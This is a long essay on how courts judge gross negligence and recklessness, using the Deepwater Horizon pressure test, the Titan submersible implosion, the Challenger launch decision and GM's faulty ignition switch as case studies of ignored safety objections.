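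The experts at trial agreed that this test is simple to read. Calvin Barnhill, who testified for Transocean, said that an inconclusive result counts as a failure. The well had passed a different pressure test that morning, but a plug had shielded the bottom section, so that test could not have revealed a leak there.

### How the crew explained the reading away

The test began at about 5 p.m. on the drill pipe, which runs from the rig down into the well. Within half an hour the readings were abnormal. BP's two well-site leaders, its senior representatives on the rig, decided to run the test instead on the kill line, a separate pipe from the rig to the blowout preventer. One of them, Donald Vidrine, gave the order.

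The pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch, about 95 times atmospheric pressure, and stayed there. Meanwhile, the crew opened the kill line and watched it for thirty minutes, and nothing came out. Both pipes led to the same well, so the two results contradicted each other. At 7:55 p.m. the well-site leaders relied on the kill line result and declared the test a success, and the Transocean crew agreed.

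Barbier found that the kill line was probably clogged, and that BP had caused this to save money. Crews put a fluid called a spacer between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart. For the spacer, BP used a leftover material as thick as tar that is normally used to plug cracks in rock. BP would otherwise have had to ship the material ashore as hazardous waste, but believed it could legally dump it in the sea once it had been down the well. An employee of the drilling-fluids contractor had pointed out that the material might plug narrow openings. None of the drilling experts at trial had heard of anyone using it this way.

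The men on the rig attributed the 1,400 psi to what they called a "bladder effect". Roughly, they thought heavy mud above a closed rubber seal was pressing on the seal and squeezing the fluid below. No witness had heard of such an effect excusing a failed test, and the same pressure should have shown up in the kill line too. Five days after the explosion, the other well-site leader, Robert Kaluza, emailed BP colleagues a detailed defence of the theory. A vice president replied with more than 500 question marks. There was testimony that Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor who died in the explosion, had suggested the idea first. Barbier thought it more likely came from Kaluza, and said that BP's men should have known better than to accept it from anybody.

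### The call to Houston

At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine phoned Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston, about a different test and also mentioned the negative pressure test. Neither man testified at the trial, so the evidence of what they said comes mostly from notes that BP's investigators took when they interviewed Hafle in July 2010, with his lawyers present.

According to the notes, Vidrine said that the kill line showed zero but the drill pipe still had pressure. Hafle told him that this was impossible "in a test that's properly lined up", and suggested checking for trapped pressure or a valve in the wrong position. Vidrine said that he was fully satisfied, and that he had watched the kill line for half an hour without seeing a drip. Hafle assumed from this that there was no problem. He told the investigators that he hadn't known the full context, or whether Vidrine was describing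 the first attempt at the test or the second.

By BP's own estimate, oil and gas started entering the well just as the call began. They did not get past the blowout preventer until about 9:38 p.m., 36 minutes after the call ended. Just starting the test again would have prevented the disaster, because the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed a valve in the blowout preventer. The crew did stop the pumps at 9:08 p.m. to check whether the returning fluid would leave a sheen on the sea, but Vidrine had them restarted at 9:14 p.m. The first explosion came at 9:49 p.m.

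BP said in its published accident report that there was "no evidence" that anyone on the rig had consulted an outsider about the pressure. Barbier called this "patently false" because the investigators knew about the call, and he inferred that they had left it out to protect BP.

### Does gross negligence need a guilty mind?

The Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, lets the government fine a company for every barrel of oil it spills. The maximum fine nearly quadruples if the spill resulted from "gross negligence or willful misconduct", but the Act defines neither term.

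The government and BP largely agreed that wilful misconduct covers both a deliberate act by someone who knows it will probably cause injury and a reckless disregard of the probable consequences. They disagreed about gross negligence. The government defined it much as California does, as an extreme departure from proper care or a failure to take even slight care, so that it differs from ordinary negligence only in degree. BP said gross negligence also requires a "culpable mental state". This is essentially the Texas test of actual awareness and conscious indifference, and BP relied mostly on Texas cases.

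Barbier sided with the government, mainly because of how Congress had written the law. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which also rewrote these fines, treats wilful misconduct as worse than gross negligence. For example, a guarantor can refuse to pay for a spill caused by the polluter's wilful misconduct, but not for one caused by its gross negligence. Both sides had classed recklessness as wilful misconduct. If gross negligence also required recklessness, every grossly negligent act would be wilful misconduct, and Congress would have had no reason to mention gross negligence separately. BP might have done better to argue that wilful misconduct covers only intentional harm, leaving recklessness for gross negligence.

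The history of the Act also favoured the government. Before 1990 the higher fine depended on "willful negligence", which an appeal court had interpreted as reckless disregard. Congress replaced "willful" with "gross", which suggests it wanted something easier to prove. BP quoted a congressman who seemed to say that gross negligence meant intentional or reckless conduct. Barbier noticed that BP had used an ellipsis to omit words describing gross negligence as "an extreme departure from reasonable conduct".

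A recent appeals court decision on the same question was so vague that Barbier couldn't tell which definition it supported. He therefore decided the case twice, once under the government's definition and once assuming that gross negligence means recklessness, and ruled against BP both times.

### The misread test

Under the government's definition, Barbier had to decide how far BP's employees had fallen below the care that the situation required. He cited an 1822 opinion in which Justice Joseph Story explained that leaving a bag of apples unguarded in the street is ordinary neglect, but leaving a bag of gold there is gross negligence. The care required for a deepwater well under high pressure is much closer to that required for the gold, and the test was the last check before the crew removed the mud.

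BP's employees also had particular reasons to worry about this well. It had been hard to drill, a valve near the bottom of the casing had given trouble just before the cementing, and Hafle had expected a poor cement job. Repeating the test would have cost very little compared with a blowout. Barbier concluded that it was an extreme departure from proper care for Vidrine to accept the result and not order another test after the call, and for Hafle not to pursue the matter. Hafle could have asked Vidrine which test he meant or looked at the well data on his own computer.

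Barbier judged recklessness by the Second Restatement of Torts, under which it is enough to know facts that would alert a reasonable person to the danger. He thought Vidrine "likely" knew such facts before speaking to Hafle and "absolutely" knew them afterwards.

### Adding up the smaller faults

Barbier had a second and independent reason for finding gross negligence. Even if the misreading was only ordinary negligence, he held, it was one of a series of negligent acts by BP that together amounted to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. These were the others:

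- BP drilled the last 100 feet of the well with little or no safety margin.
- It ran the casing into the well without a filter at the bottom and with the troublesome valve in the wrong mode.
- It didn't verify that the valve had later closed properly.
- It skipped a cement bond log, a measurement that can show whether the cement is in place.
- It used the leftover plugging material as a spacer.
- It let other work go on while the crew was replacing the mud, which made the well harder to monitor.
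- It didn't give the crew a schedule for replacing the mud.

He described the decisions about the last 100 feet, the bond log and the spacer as profit-driven.

It is fair to consider a firm's faults together because safety precautions often back each other up, so the risks multiply. Suppose a well has three independent barriers, each of which fails once in 100 wells when people do their jobs properly. All three will fail together, causing a blowout, once in a million wells. If careless work makes one barrier fail once in 20 wells, a blowout becomes five times as likely. The same carelessness on all three makes it 125 times as likely, or one in 8,000.

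The faults at Macondo also compounded one another. Skipping the bond log left the negative pressure test as the only remaining check on the cement, and BP's choice of spacer then spoiled that test.

This reasoning works well for an objective standard, because a court can compare the total risk with what a careful company would have accepted. It works less well for showing that someone was aware of the total risk. Barbier wrote that the series of faults showed "a conscious disregard of known risks", but different people had made the decisions, and he didn't name one person who had disregarded all those risks. He came closest with John Guide, a manager in Houston who had skipped the bond log and gone ahead with the cementing despite the trouble with the valve.

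BP later asked Barbier to withdraw this part of the ruling, arguing that he had relied on expert testimony he should have excluded. He refused. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order* on BP's motion to amend the findings (2014), he noted that the request did not concern his finding on the misread test, so BP would still have been grossly negligent even if he had granted the request.

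### Why only BP?

Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He called BP's conduct reckless and the other two companies' conduct negligent.

Transocean's crew had carried out the test and seen the 1,400 psi, and they had the authority to stop work. They later tried to shut the well about ten minutes too late, and the company had maintained the blowout preventer badly. Barbier thought the most important difference between the companies was that BP's Vidrine had heard Hafle's objection and the crew had not. No evidence suggests that Vidrine told them. BP also had the final say on the result and had engineers onshore to help. It had chosen the spacer that clogged the kill line and had moved the test away from the drill pipe, where, according to BP's own expert, the crew would have read it correctly.

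Barbier also considered that BP had made its choices over days, while most of Transocean's failures came in a fast-moving emergency that BP had created. Transocean's crew had been paying attention, too. When the pressure jumped at 9:17 p.m., they shut down three pumps at once and sent someone to investigate. Their later response to the leak was wrong, but Barbier didn't think it showed conscious disregard of a known risk.

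Halliburton's share of the fault was low, at 3%, for another reason. Barbier called its conduct over the cement "egregious". It was slow to test the mixture and didn't disclose all its results, and after the accident its staff ran off-the-record tests and destroyed computer simulations. But he also found that the cement had gone to the wrong place in the well and would have failed however good it was. Because the bad mixture didn't cause the blowout, Halliburton wasn't legally at fault for the mixture. Its 3% was for failing to notice a change in pressure between 9:08 and 9:14 p.m., which Transocean's crew also missed. So the low figure doesn't mean that Halliburton behaved much better than BP.

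### What the label was worth

The maximum fine for an ordinary spill was $1,100 a barrel. *Judge Rejects BP Attempt to Lower Fines* (2015), from the university group GOMURC, reports that Barbier put the spill at 3.19 million barrels and set the maximum for gross negligence at $4,300 a barrel. At that volume, the finding of gross negligence raised the most BP could be fined from about $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion, an increase of about $10.2 billion. BP had argued for a maximum of $3,000 a barrel, according to Marine Link's *BP Bid to Cut Gulf Spill Fine Denied* (2015), which would have limited the fine to $9.57 billion.

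BP settled before Barbier chose a figure. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion plus interest, about $1,724 a barrel and 40% of the maximum. That is still about $2 billion more than BP could have owed for ordinary negligence. The penalty was part of a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states, which Barbier signed on 4 April 2016, as ECO Magazine reported in *Judge Finalizes $20.8 Billion Penalty for Deepwater Horizon Oil Disaster*.

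BP had also argued that it shouldn't pay the higher fine for its employees' misconduct unless the company had authorised or approved it. Barbier disagreed, because in 1990 Congress had removed a rule that tied the higher fine to what managers knew. He also thought the conduct bad enough to deserve punitive damages for private claimants, but the appeal court above him generally allows them in maritime cases only if the misconduct came from company policy or involved an official who makes policy. Vidrine and Hafle didn't make policy. Barbier plainly disliked this rule, and remarked that the oil and gas would hardly behave differently if an executive had misread the test. He added that BP would have been liable under the West Coast appeal court's rule, which requires only that the employees were managers acting within their jobs.

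### Did Vidrine believe the test had passed?

BP had a stronger argument on the facts than on the wording of the Act. A man who sincerely believes that a test has passed is mistaken about the danger it was meant to reveal, not consciously disregarding it. The men on the rig are also unlikely to have expected a blowout, since it would have put their own lives at risk. Anderson and the others in the drillers' cabin died there. Vidrine told Hafle that he was satisfied with the test, and Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect days later, though by then he had an obvious interest in justifying his actions.

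This is decent evidence that the men thought the danger was small, but it isn't conclusive, because reckless people rarely want an accident either.

Barbier's main answer was that belief didn't matter under the definition he had adopted. He also doubted that this was an honest mistake, because the test was so easy to read and because Vidrine later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" and that the drill pipe pressure had concerned him. Hafle's objection came after that.

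This is a good answer to a charge of gross negligence as the government defined it. It is less convincing as support for Barbier's claim that BP would also lose under its own definition, which required actual awareness of the risk. Barbier treated that definition as equivalent to recklessness, and then used a version of recklessness that covers people who know the facts but don't appreciate the danger. He found that a "reasonable company man" would have realised that people would probably be hurt, but did not clearly find that Vidrine realised it. The finding about awareness is firmer for Hafle, who "clearly understood" that conflicting pressures meant a failed test, but he wasn't on the rig and may have misunderstood which test Vidrine meant.

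A jury could still have found that Vidrine was aware of a substantial risk. By his own account he was uneasy about the drill pipe, and then a senior engineer told him that the readings made no sense. Someone in that position knows at least that he can't explain the result, and on Treiman's view that may be enough if he also sees that the risk could well be large. But Vidrine spoke of his unease only after the explosion, when he had reason to present himself as the cautious one. Barbier gave little weight to Vidrine's claim, made in the same interviews, that the Transocean crew had joked about his concern. The evidence of his awareness might be enough to win a civil suit in Texas, but proving that awareness beyond reasonable doubt would be difficult.

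### The criminal cases

BP and Transocean pleaded guilty to crimes over the disaster. EPA's *Deepwater Horizon* lists BP's plea agreement at $4 billion and Transocean's at $400 million. BP admitted that its well-site leaders had supervised the pressure test negligently and that its negligence had helped cause the eleven deaths.

Prosecutors also charged Vidrine and Kaluza personally. According to Insurance Journal (2016), the 2012 indictment charged each man with eleven counts of involuntary manslaughter and eleven of seaman's manslaughter, a separate crime for deaths on ships. Each also faced a pollution charge. A judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter counts, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2015 because the men's work didn't involve running the vessel.

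In December 2015 Justice Department prosecutors also dropped the involuntary manslaughter counts. In their court filing, they said only that this was "in the interests of justice" (Insurance Journal, 2015). But Lincoln Daily News, in *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*, reports that the government had reviewed the case and decided it did not meet the criteria for gross negligence. In August 2012 the department had filed a memorandum in the civil case with a section headed "The Negative Pressure Test: The Epitome of Gross Negligence" (U.S. Department of Justice, 2012).

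The two positions can be reconciled. To convict someone of involuntary manslaughter, federal courts generally require a wanton or reckless disregard for human life, a much higher standard than the definition the government had persuaded Barbier to adopt. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that disregard beyond reasonable doubt for each man individually.

That left the pollution charge, a misdemeanour. Kaluza went to trial in February 2016. His lawyer said that Kaluza's shift had ended and that he wasn't the one who misread the test, and other rig workers supported this. The jury acquitted him in under two hours, according to ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case*. Vidrine had pleaded guilty in December 2015. The Associated Press (2016) reported that a judge sentenced him to ten months' probation on 6 April 2016.

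## The engineer who objected to the Titan submersible

BP's Mark Hafle questioned the Deepwater Horizon's pressure test by phone less than an hour before the explosion. OceanGate, an American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, had more than five years to consider the warnings about its submersible, the Titan. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded at a depth of 3,363 metres, killing all five people aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

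The passengers sat inside a carbon fibre cylinder five inches thick, with a titanium dome at each end. At the wreck, about 3,800 metres down, the water pressure is nearly 380 times that of the air at the surface. Rush chose carbon fibre because it is lighter than steel or titanium, which made the submersible easier to transport and launch. But carbon fibre hulls consist of many thin layers that can separate, a failure known as delamination.

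According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a contractor calculated that the hull would survive to about 13,200 metres. The first bad sign came in a June 2016 test, when a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200 metres, only a little deeper than the *Titanic* wreck.

### Lochridge's inspection report

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the nearly finished submersible in January 2018 and reported on more than thirty parts of it, from the hull to the battery straps. His internal report (OceanGate, 2018) includes photographs of offcuts from the ends of the carbon cylinder, with visible voids and delamination. He warned of "potential inter-laminar fatigue due to pressure cycling", meaning that the layers might gradually separate as each dive squeezed and released the hull.

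He asked for a non-destructive scan of the hull to find hidden flaws, and he wanted to see the results before anyone dived in the submersible. He wanted the same check on the glue between the hull's cylinder and its titanium end rings. The engineering director had already refused to show him the test records for the viewport.

The cover letter to Lochridge's warning went to the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the directors of human resources, engineering and operations, according to an email in OSHA's *OceanGate manned submersible Cyclops 2* (2018). Rush met Lochridge the next day and recorded the conversation. He said Lochridge's experience clearly gave him "serious concerns about the safety" of the Titan at "the very fundamental level". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days after the meeting.

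Two weeks later, the company began test dives. Fifteen of the first 18 carried at least a pilot, though none went deeper than 37 metres.

Lochridge complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, under a law that protects seamen who report dangers. OceanGate sued him for breach of contract and, as Good Morning America reported, called his complaint false. They settled in November 2018, and he dropped the complaint. Neither the OSHA investigator nor the Coast Guard officer responsible for inspections could later recall any contact between their agencies about OceanGate.

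### A letter from the industry

That March, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, sent Rush a letter about the Titan, signed by dozens of people in the submersible industry. The signatories warned that his "experimental" approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic". They urged him to follow the rules of a classification society, an independent organisation that reviews a vessel's design, witnesses its tests and surveys it regularly.

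The society never formally sent the letter, but one of the signatories testified that Rush had received it. The same man said that Rush, in a later conversation, called classification "too expensive" and "not doable". The letter was much less specific than Lochridge's report. It objected to how OceanGate was working but didn't identify a flaw in the hull.

OceanGate responded in a 2019 blog post that classification could not ensure safety by itself because it did not check whether operators followed their own procedures. That is true, but it does not justify going without an independent check of the design.

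### The hull that cracked and the hull that imploded

During several dives in 2019, people inside the Titan heard cracking. In June an employee noticed a hairline crack in the cylinder, which turned out to have started from a delamination beneath the surface. The director of engineering, who had designed the hull, said he told Rush that the hull was "done" and that he would not sign off on that summer's Titanic expedition. OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards. But it also cancelled the expedition, sent the hull for more testing and then scrapped it.

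The hull Lochridge inspected never went to the Titanic. The one that imploded was a second hull, which OceanGate built by a different method. If Rush had lived to face trial, one of his better arguments would have been that Lochridge's warnings were about a different hull. The Texas Supreme Court made a similar distinction in the U-Haul case, between old brakes in general and the brakes on one particular truck.

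The argument has limits, though. Lochridge had warned that repeated dives might pull the layers apart, and the first hull did delaminate. In tests for the replacement, one scale model imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped testing another at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail. The company blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed its method again, curing the hull in five one-inch layers and gluing each to the next. It never tested a scale model made that way, but it successfully tested the full-size hull to the equivalent of 4,200 metres, about 9% deeper than the wreck. Rush therefore knew that this kind of hull could fail, but also that the one he was using had passed its test.

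### The bang on dive 80

On 15 July 2022, the people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from the wreck. A boat crew on the surface heard it too. Rush said the submersible had shifted in its frame, according to the BBC.

OceanGate had fitted the hull with two kinds of sensor. Acoustic sensors detected tiny cracks and showed the pilot a yellow warning after 30 in a dive and a red one after 50. The company had set those levels using noise from the cracked first hull and the failed scale models, which it had built differently from this one. The acoustic sensors recorded a burst of activity around the time of the bang, but on later dives they never picked up a signal that would have triggered a warning.

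The other sensors were strain gauges, which measure how much the hull deforms. OceanGate plotted their readings against time, which made it hard to compare dives. After the accident, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board plotted them against depth. Before dive 80 the lines were straight, as expected of a sound hull, which deforms in proportion to the pressure on it. Afterwards, some of the lines bent at shallow depths and straightened out further down. That fits a hull whose layers have separated, because separated layers can move independently until the water presses them together.

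Rush looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more dives that month, two of them to the wreck. OceanGate then left it uncovered in a Newfoundland car park until early 2023, and that spring towed it about 2,900 miles across open ocean. It probably suffered further damage during those months, perhaps from ice or battering during the tow, and it imploded on its next deep dive.

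By then the Titan had reached the wreck 13 times, which may have reassured people more than it should have. A hull with a one in ten chance of imploding on each dive would still survive 13 dives about a quarter of the time, and this hull was getting weaker.

### Unaware, but of what?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the implosion mainly on OceanGate's inadequate engineering. It found that the company was "unaware" of the hull's actual strength and did not know after dive 80 that the hull was damaged and needed to come out of service immediately. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) lists similar failures of design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and adds that OceanGate should have analysed the 2022 data and acted on it. The investigators do not seem to agree completely on where the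 hull failed. Divernet's *'Reckless disregard for safety'* reports that the Coast Guard thought the probable failure point was a glued joint at the front dome, while the NTSB pointed to the layers of the cylinder. Lochridge had asked for a scan of both the cylinder and its glued joints.

Rush could have been reckless, not just negligent, even if he was "unaware" that the hull was delaminating. It would be enough that he was aware of a substantial risk that it might fail. The head of marine operations, the designer of the first hull and dozens of outside experts had told him about that risk, and he had seen one hull crack and several models fail. The phrase "see what happens" suggests that he didn't know how large the risk was, but on Treiman's view, knowing that a risk could well be large may be enough.

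Rush went on the dives himself, so he presumably expected to survive them, but he could have expected that and still thought there was a fair chance he was wrong. On this evidence a jury could reasonably have found him reckless, though his lawyers could have cited the passed pressure test and his own reading of the sensors in his defense.

The Coast Guard's board concluded that Rush "exhibited negligence", Courthouse News reports. gCaptain reports that if he had survived, the board would have recommended revoking his mariner's credentials and referring the case to the Justice Department under the seaman's manslaughter statute. Prosecutors would still have had to decide whether to charge him.

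### Why ordinary negligence can be enough at sea

That statute is *Misconduct or neglect of ship officers* (2010), section 1115 of title 18 of the United States Code. It covers any captain, engineer, pilot or other person employed on a vessel whose "misconduct, negligence, or inattention to his duties" kills someone, and it carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. Congress first passed a version in 1838, after a series of deadly steamboat explosions.

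The statute uses the word "negligence" without "gross" or "criminal" before it, and most courts have read it to mean an ordinary failure of care. Professional Mariner attributes the stiff penalty to the special duty that a ship's officers owe to the people who depend on them. Negligent homicide under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, so a ship's captain can go to prison for a lapse that on land might lead only to a civil suit.

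Some courts, however, have required gross negligence. Marine News (2006) noted that Florida was an exception for this reason. A federal judge in California also required it in the case of Jerry Boylan, captain of the dive boat *Conception*, on which 34 people died in a fire. The judge threw out the first indictment in 2022 because it did not allege gross negligence. Prosecutors charged Boylan again, and a jury found him guilty, as Marine Link's *Seaman's Manslaughter* (2024) records.

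The statute makes executives much harder to convict. If a corporation owns the ship, its managers are guilty only if they "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the misconduct or neglect, according to *Seaman's Manslaughter* (Hilder and Creech, 2019). Rush was chief executive, but he was also the pilot, which exposed him to conviction for simple negligence. If he had stayed ashore and sent an employee, prosecutors would have had to meet the harder test. His decision to pilot the Titan himself is also the best evidence that he believed in it.

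The statute punishes neglect of a person's duties on the vessel, so Rush's lawyers could also have argued that it didn't cover most of his mistakes, which were decisions he made ashore about design, testing and storage. The charges against BP's well-site leaders failed on a related point, because their work did not involve running the vessel. But a pilot's duties surely include deciding whether his craft is fit to dive.

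### The civil claims

One of the dead was Paul-Henri Nargeolet, a French diver who had visited the Titanic many times. In August 2024 his family sued OceanGate, Rush's estate and several others in Washington state for more than $50 million. The family alleges gross negligence and claims that Rush did not disclose important facts about the Titan's flaws. OceanGate declined to comment at the time.

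None of the official investigations decides those claims. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says in *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) that it does not address civil or criminal liability. Federal law also bars private claimants from using a Coast Guard casualty report as evidence, so the family must prove the same facts through witnesses and original documents. Even if they win, OceanGate may have little money left to pay them. It suspended operations in July 2023, The Jerusalem Post reports.

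### The night before Challenger

The best-known objection by engineers in American history came on the evening of 27 January 1986, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, wanted to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap, and the forecast was below freezing. The coldest launch until then, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), had also had the worst leak of hot gas past the seals.

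Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson explained this to NASA by teleconference, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching with the joints any colder than 53°F. NASA's managers objected that seals had also leaked on a warm day, and that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the night before a launch. Thiokol asked for a break. While the line was muted, a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so another manager signed it in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

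The engineers had been right about the cold, but they presented their case badly. The presidential Rogers Commission noted that nobody had compared joint temperature with seal damage across all the earlier flights. The seals had been damaged on all four launches with the joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage.

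### Is getting used to a risk a defence?

After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch decision came out of a slow process she called the "normalization of deviance". She disagreed with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers first found a damaged seal after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage, so they investigated, decided that there was enough safety margin, and flew again. The next time they saw similar damage, it was within their experience. Each decision made the next one easier, and on Vaughan's account everyone was following the rules as they understood them.

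Even if she is right, the managers may have been reckless, depending on what "they had come to see the risk as acceptable" means. If they believed the chance of disaster was tiny, they could have a defence to recklessness, because they would not have been aware of a substantial risk. If they knew the chance was considerable and thought it worth taking, that is no defence on the usual view, and it comes close to a description of recklessness.

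NASA's records give some support to both recklessness and negligence. From 1982 the agency listed the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. In 1985, after worse damage, it formally barred launches, but a manager waived the restriction for one flight after another. He may have thought the danger was remote, but he had to know about the restriction to waive it. A prosecutor could present this history as a series of warnings that officials had signed.

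Vaughan's account also explains the earlier flights better than the last one. On 27 January the engineers said this launch was different. Lund had agreed with them, then changed his mind without seeing any new test result. He could say that the discussion during the break had persuaded him there was enough margin, but he could not say that he had stopped noticing the problem. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had a much simpler defence, because nobody had told them about the objection. The government never prosecuted anyone.

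A company cannot defeat a claim of negligence by showing that it had come to treat the risk as normal. Judge Learned Hand held in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932) that a whole industry can be careless, so following its customs is not always enough. A single company's habits should be an even weaker defence.

People often apply Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to the Titan, but it only partly fits. OceanGate did base its alarm on the noises of a hull that had already cracked, and it explained away a bang that should have stopped the dives. But Vaughan was describing an organisation where nearly everyone had come to see the danger as normal, whereas OceanGate got rid of senior people who kept saying it wasn't.

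### What gives an objection legal weight

In court, an objection is evidence of what the listener knew and of what a reasonable person would have done after hearing it, even if the objection was wrong.

The objector's expertise affects both recklessness and negligence. OceanGate stressed in its lawsuit that Lochridge was not an engineer, but he was an experienced submersible pilot, and he was asking for a scan, not claiming to know what it would show. Rush could not say that the 2019 engineering director lacked engineering expertise, because the director had designed the hull that he was refusing to approve.

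How specific a warning is probably matters most, because courts ask whether the defendant was aware of a particular risk. Lochridge named the part, the way it might fail and the test that would show whether he was right. Boisjoly and Thompson named the part, the cause and a temperature. The industry letter would be weaker evidence by itself. A long list of complaints can also make the important one easier to miss, and a manager might claim to have overlooked the warning about delamination because it was listed with complaints about zip ties and missing bolts.

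That excuse depends on how the warning arrived. A similar excuse helped U-Haul because nobody proved that a manager had seen the repair record. An Uber employee's email before a fatal test-car crash raises the same problem of proof. Rush's own recording, however, shows that he had understood Lochridge's concern, and defendants rarely supply such good evidence of their own awareness.

A decision-maker who rejects an objection for good reasons may be neither reckless nor negligent, even if he turns out to be wrong. Employees told investigators that scanning a hull as thick as the Titan's was impractical or impossible, which is a legitimate response to Lochridge's request. But if nobody could inspect the hull, OceanGate had even more reason to find out how many dives it would last, for example by testing models until they failed. The Thiokol managers' reply that seals had leaked in warm weather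 too was relevant, though the full flight record would have refuted it.

Retaliation is harder to interpret. A jury may infer from a quick dismissal that managers understood the warning and wanted to suppress it, but the managers may have sincerely thought the employee was wrong and disruptive. Thiokol removed McDonald from his job after he testified about the teleconference, and reinstated him when members of Congress protested. This reflects badly on the company, but because it happened after the launch, it is little evidence of what anyone believed the night before.

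When a firm punishes people who object, its managers also hear fewer objections. This is one reason for whistleblower laws, including newer ones that cover AI developers. The Coast Guard's board found that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. After OceanGate's third director of engineering left in 2023, the most senior person remaining in the department was a software engineer.

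## The General Motors ignition switch and whose knowledge counts

Stockton Rush heard most of the warnings about the Titan himself, so a jury could have asked what he knew. At General Motors (GM), engineers, safety investigators and lawyers each knew part of what was wrong with an ignition switch. For years nobody combined what they knew, and GM did not start recalling the cars until February 2014. The legal question is whether a company can be treated as knowing something that no single employee knew.

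### A key that turned too easily

GM installed the switch in small cars such as the Saturn Ion, launched in 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. That shut off the engine and the power assistance for the steering and brakes. It also cut power to the airbag control module, so the same fault could cause a crash and keep the airbags from inflating.

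GM sold an ignition switch that took less torque to turn out of "run" than its own specification required. The specification set a minimum of 15 newton-centimetres, roughly the torque from a 300-gram weight hanging five centimetres from the centre of the key.

GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept a front airbag from inflating, according to the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The compensation fund that the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran for GM accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, totals that also appear in IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). AP's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* gives a third figure of at least 169 deaths linked to the switch. These counts don't all measure the same thing, since GM's covers only crashes with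 a possible airbag failure caused by the switch.

### Who knew what

The best-known account of the delay is by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whose law firm interviewed more than 230 people for GM's board. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate committee that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification.

That engineer was Ray DeGiorgio. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly found the torque too low, but fixing it would have meant further changes and delay. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) recounts that he told the supplier to carry on, and signed an email "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio". In April 2006, after many complaints from colleagues, he approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. Nobody could tell the two switches apart without dismantling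 them. Investigators later spent years trying to explain why the newer cars had so few airbag failures. When one of them asked DeGiorgio about changes to the switch, he said there had been none that mattered.

Fortune (2014) describes the replacement as secret, but GM later admitted that other engineers knew about it and that one of them recorded it in a note in March 2007. The information was in GM's files but did not reach the people who needed it.

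A second group of engineers, who had to decide what to do about the stalling, classed it as a matter of "customer convenience", a phrase that Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes from the Valukas report. They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Because they had decided this was not a safety problem, they considered whether each fix was worth the money, and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's performance manager thought that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but he was not thinking about the airbags either.

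*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a February 2005 notice in which GM told dealers, but not customers, that the engine could stall, and suggested that drivers take unnecessary items off their key rings. A longer bulletin replaced it later that year. The senior manager of GM's product investigations group kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. Only about 430 customers received the plastic key insert that the bulletin offered.

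GM's lawyers had files on crash after crash in which the airbags had failed and the car's data recorder showed the key in "accessory" or "off". As early as April 2007, researchers outside GM, at Indiana University, studied a crash that had killed two Wisconsin teenagers and suggested that the key's position had disabled the airbags, citing GM's own bulletin. By early 2011 some of GM's lawyers realised that several cases involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch, and outside lawyers warned that GM might have to pay punitive damages. The in-house lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the product investigations group that July. The group assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by the following March.

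Then a team from GM went to a salvage yard to look for electrical faults and noticed how easily the key turned in a wrecked Cobalt. They bought fish-weighing scales from a local bait shop to measure the force needed to turn it. One of the engineers found the old bulletin and reported the next day that the switch was probably why the airbags had failed. More careful tests in May 2012 confirmed that most of the older cars had weak switches.

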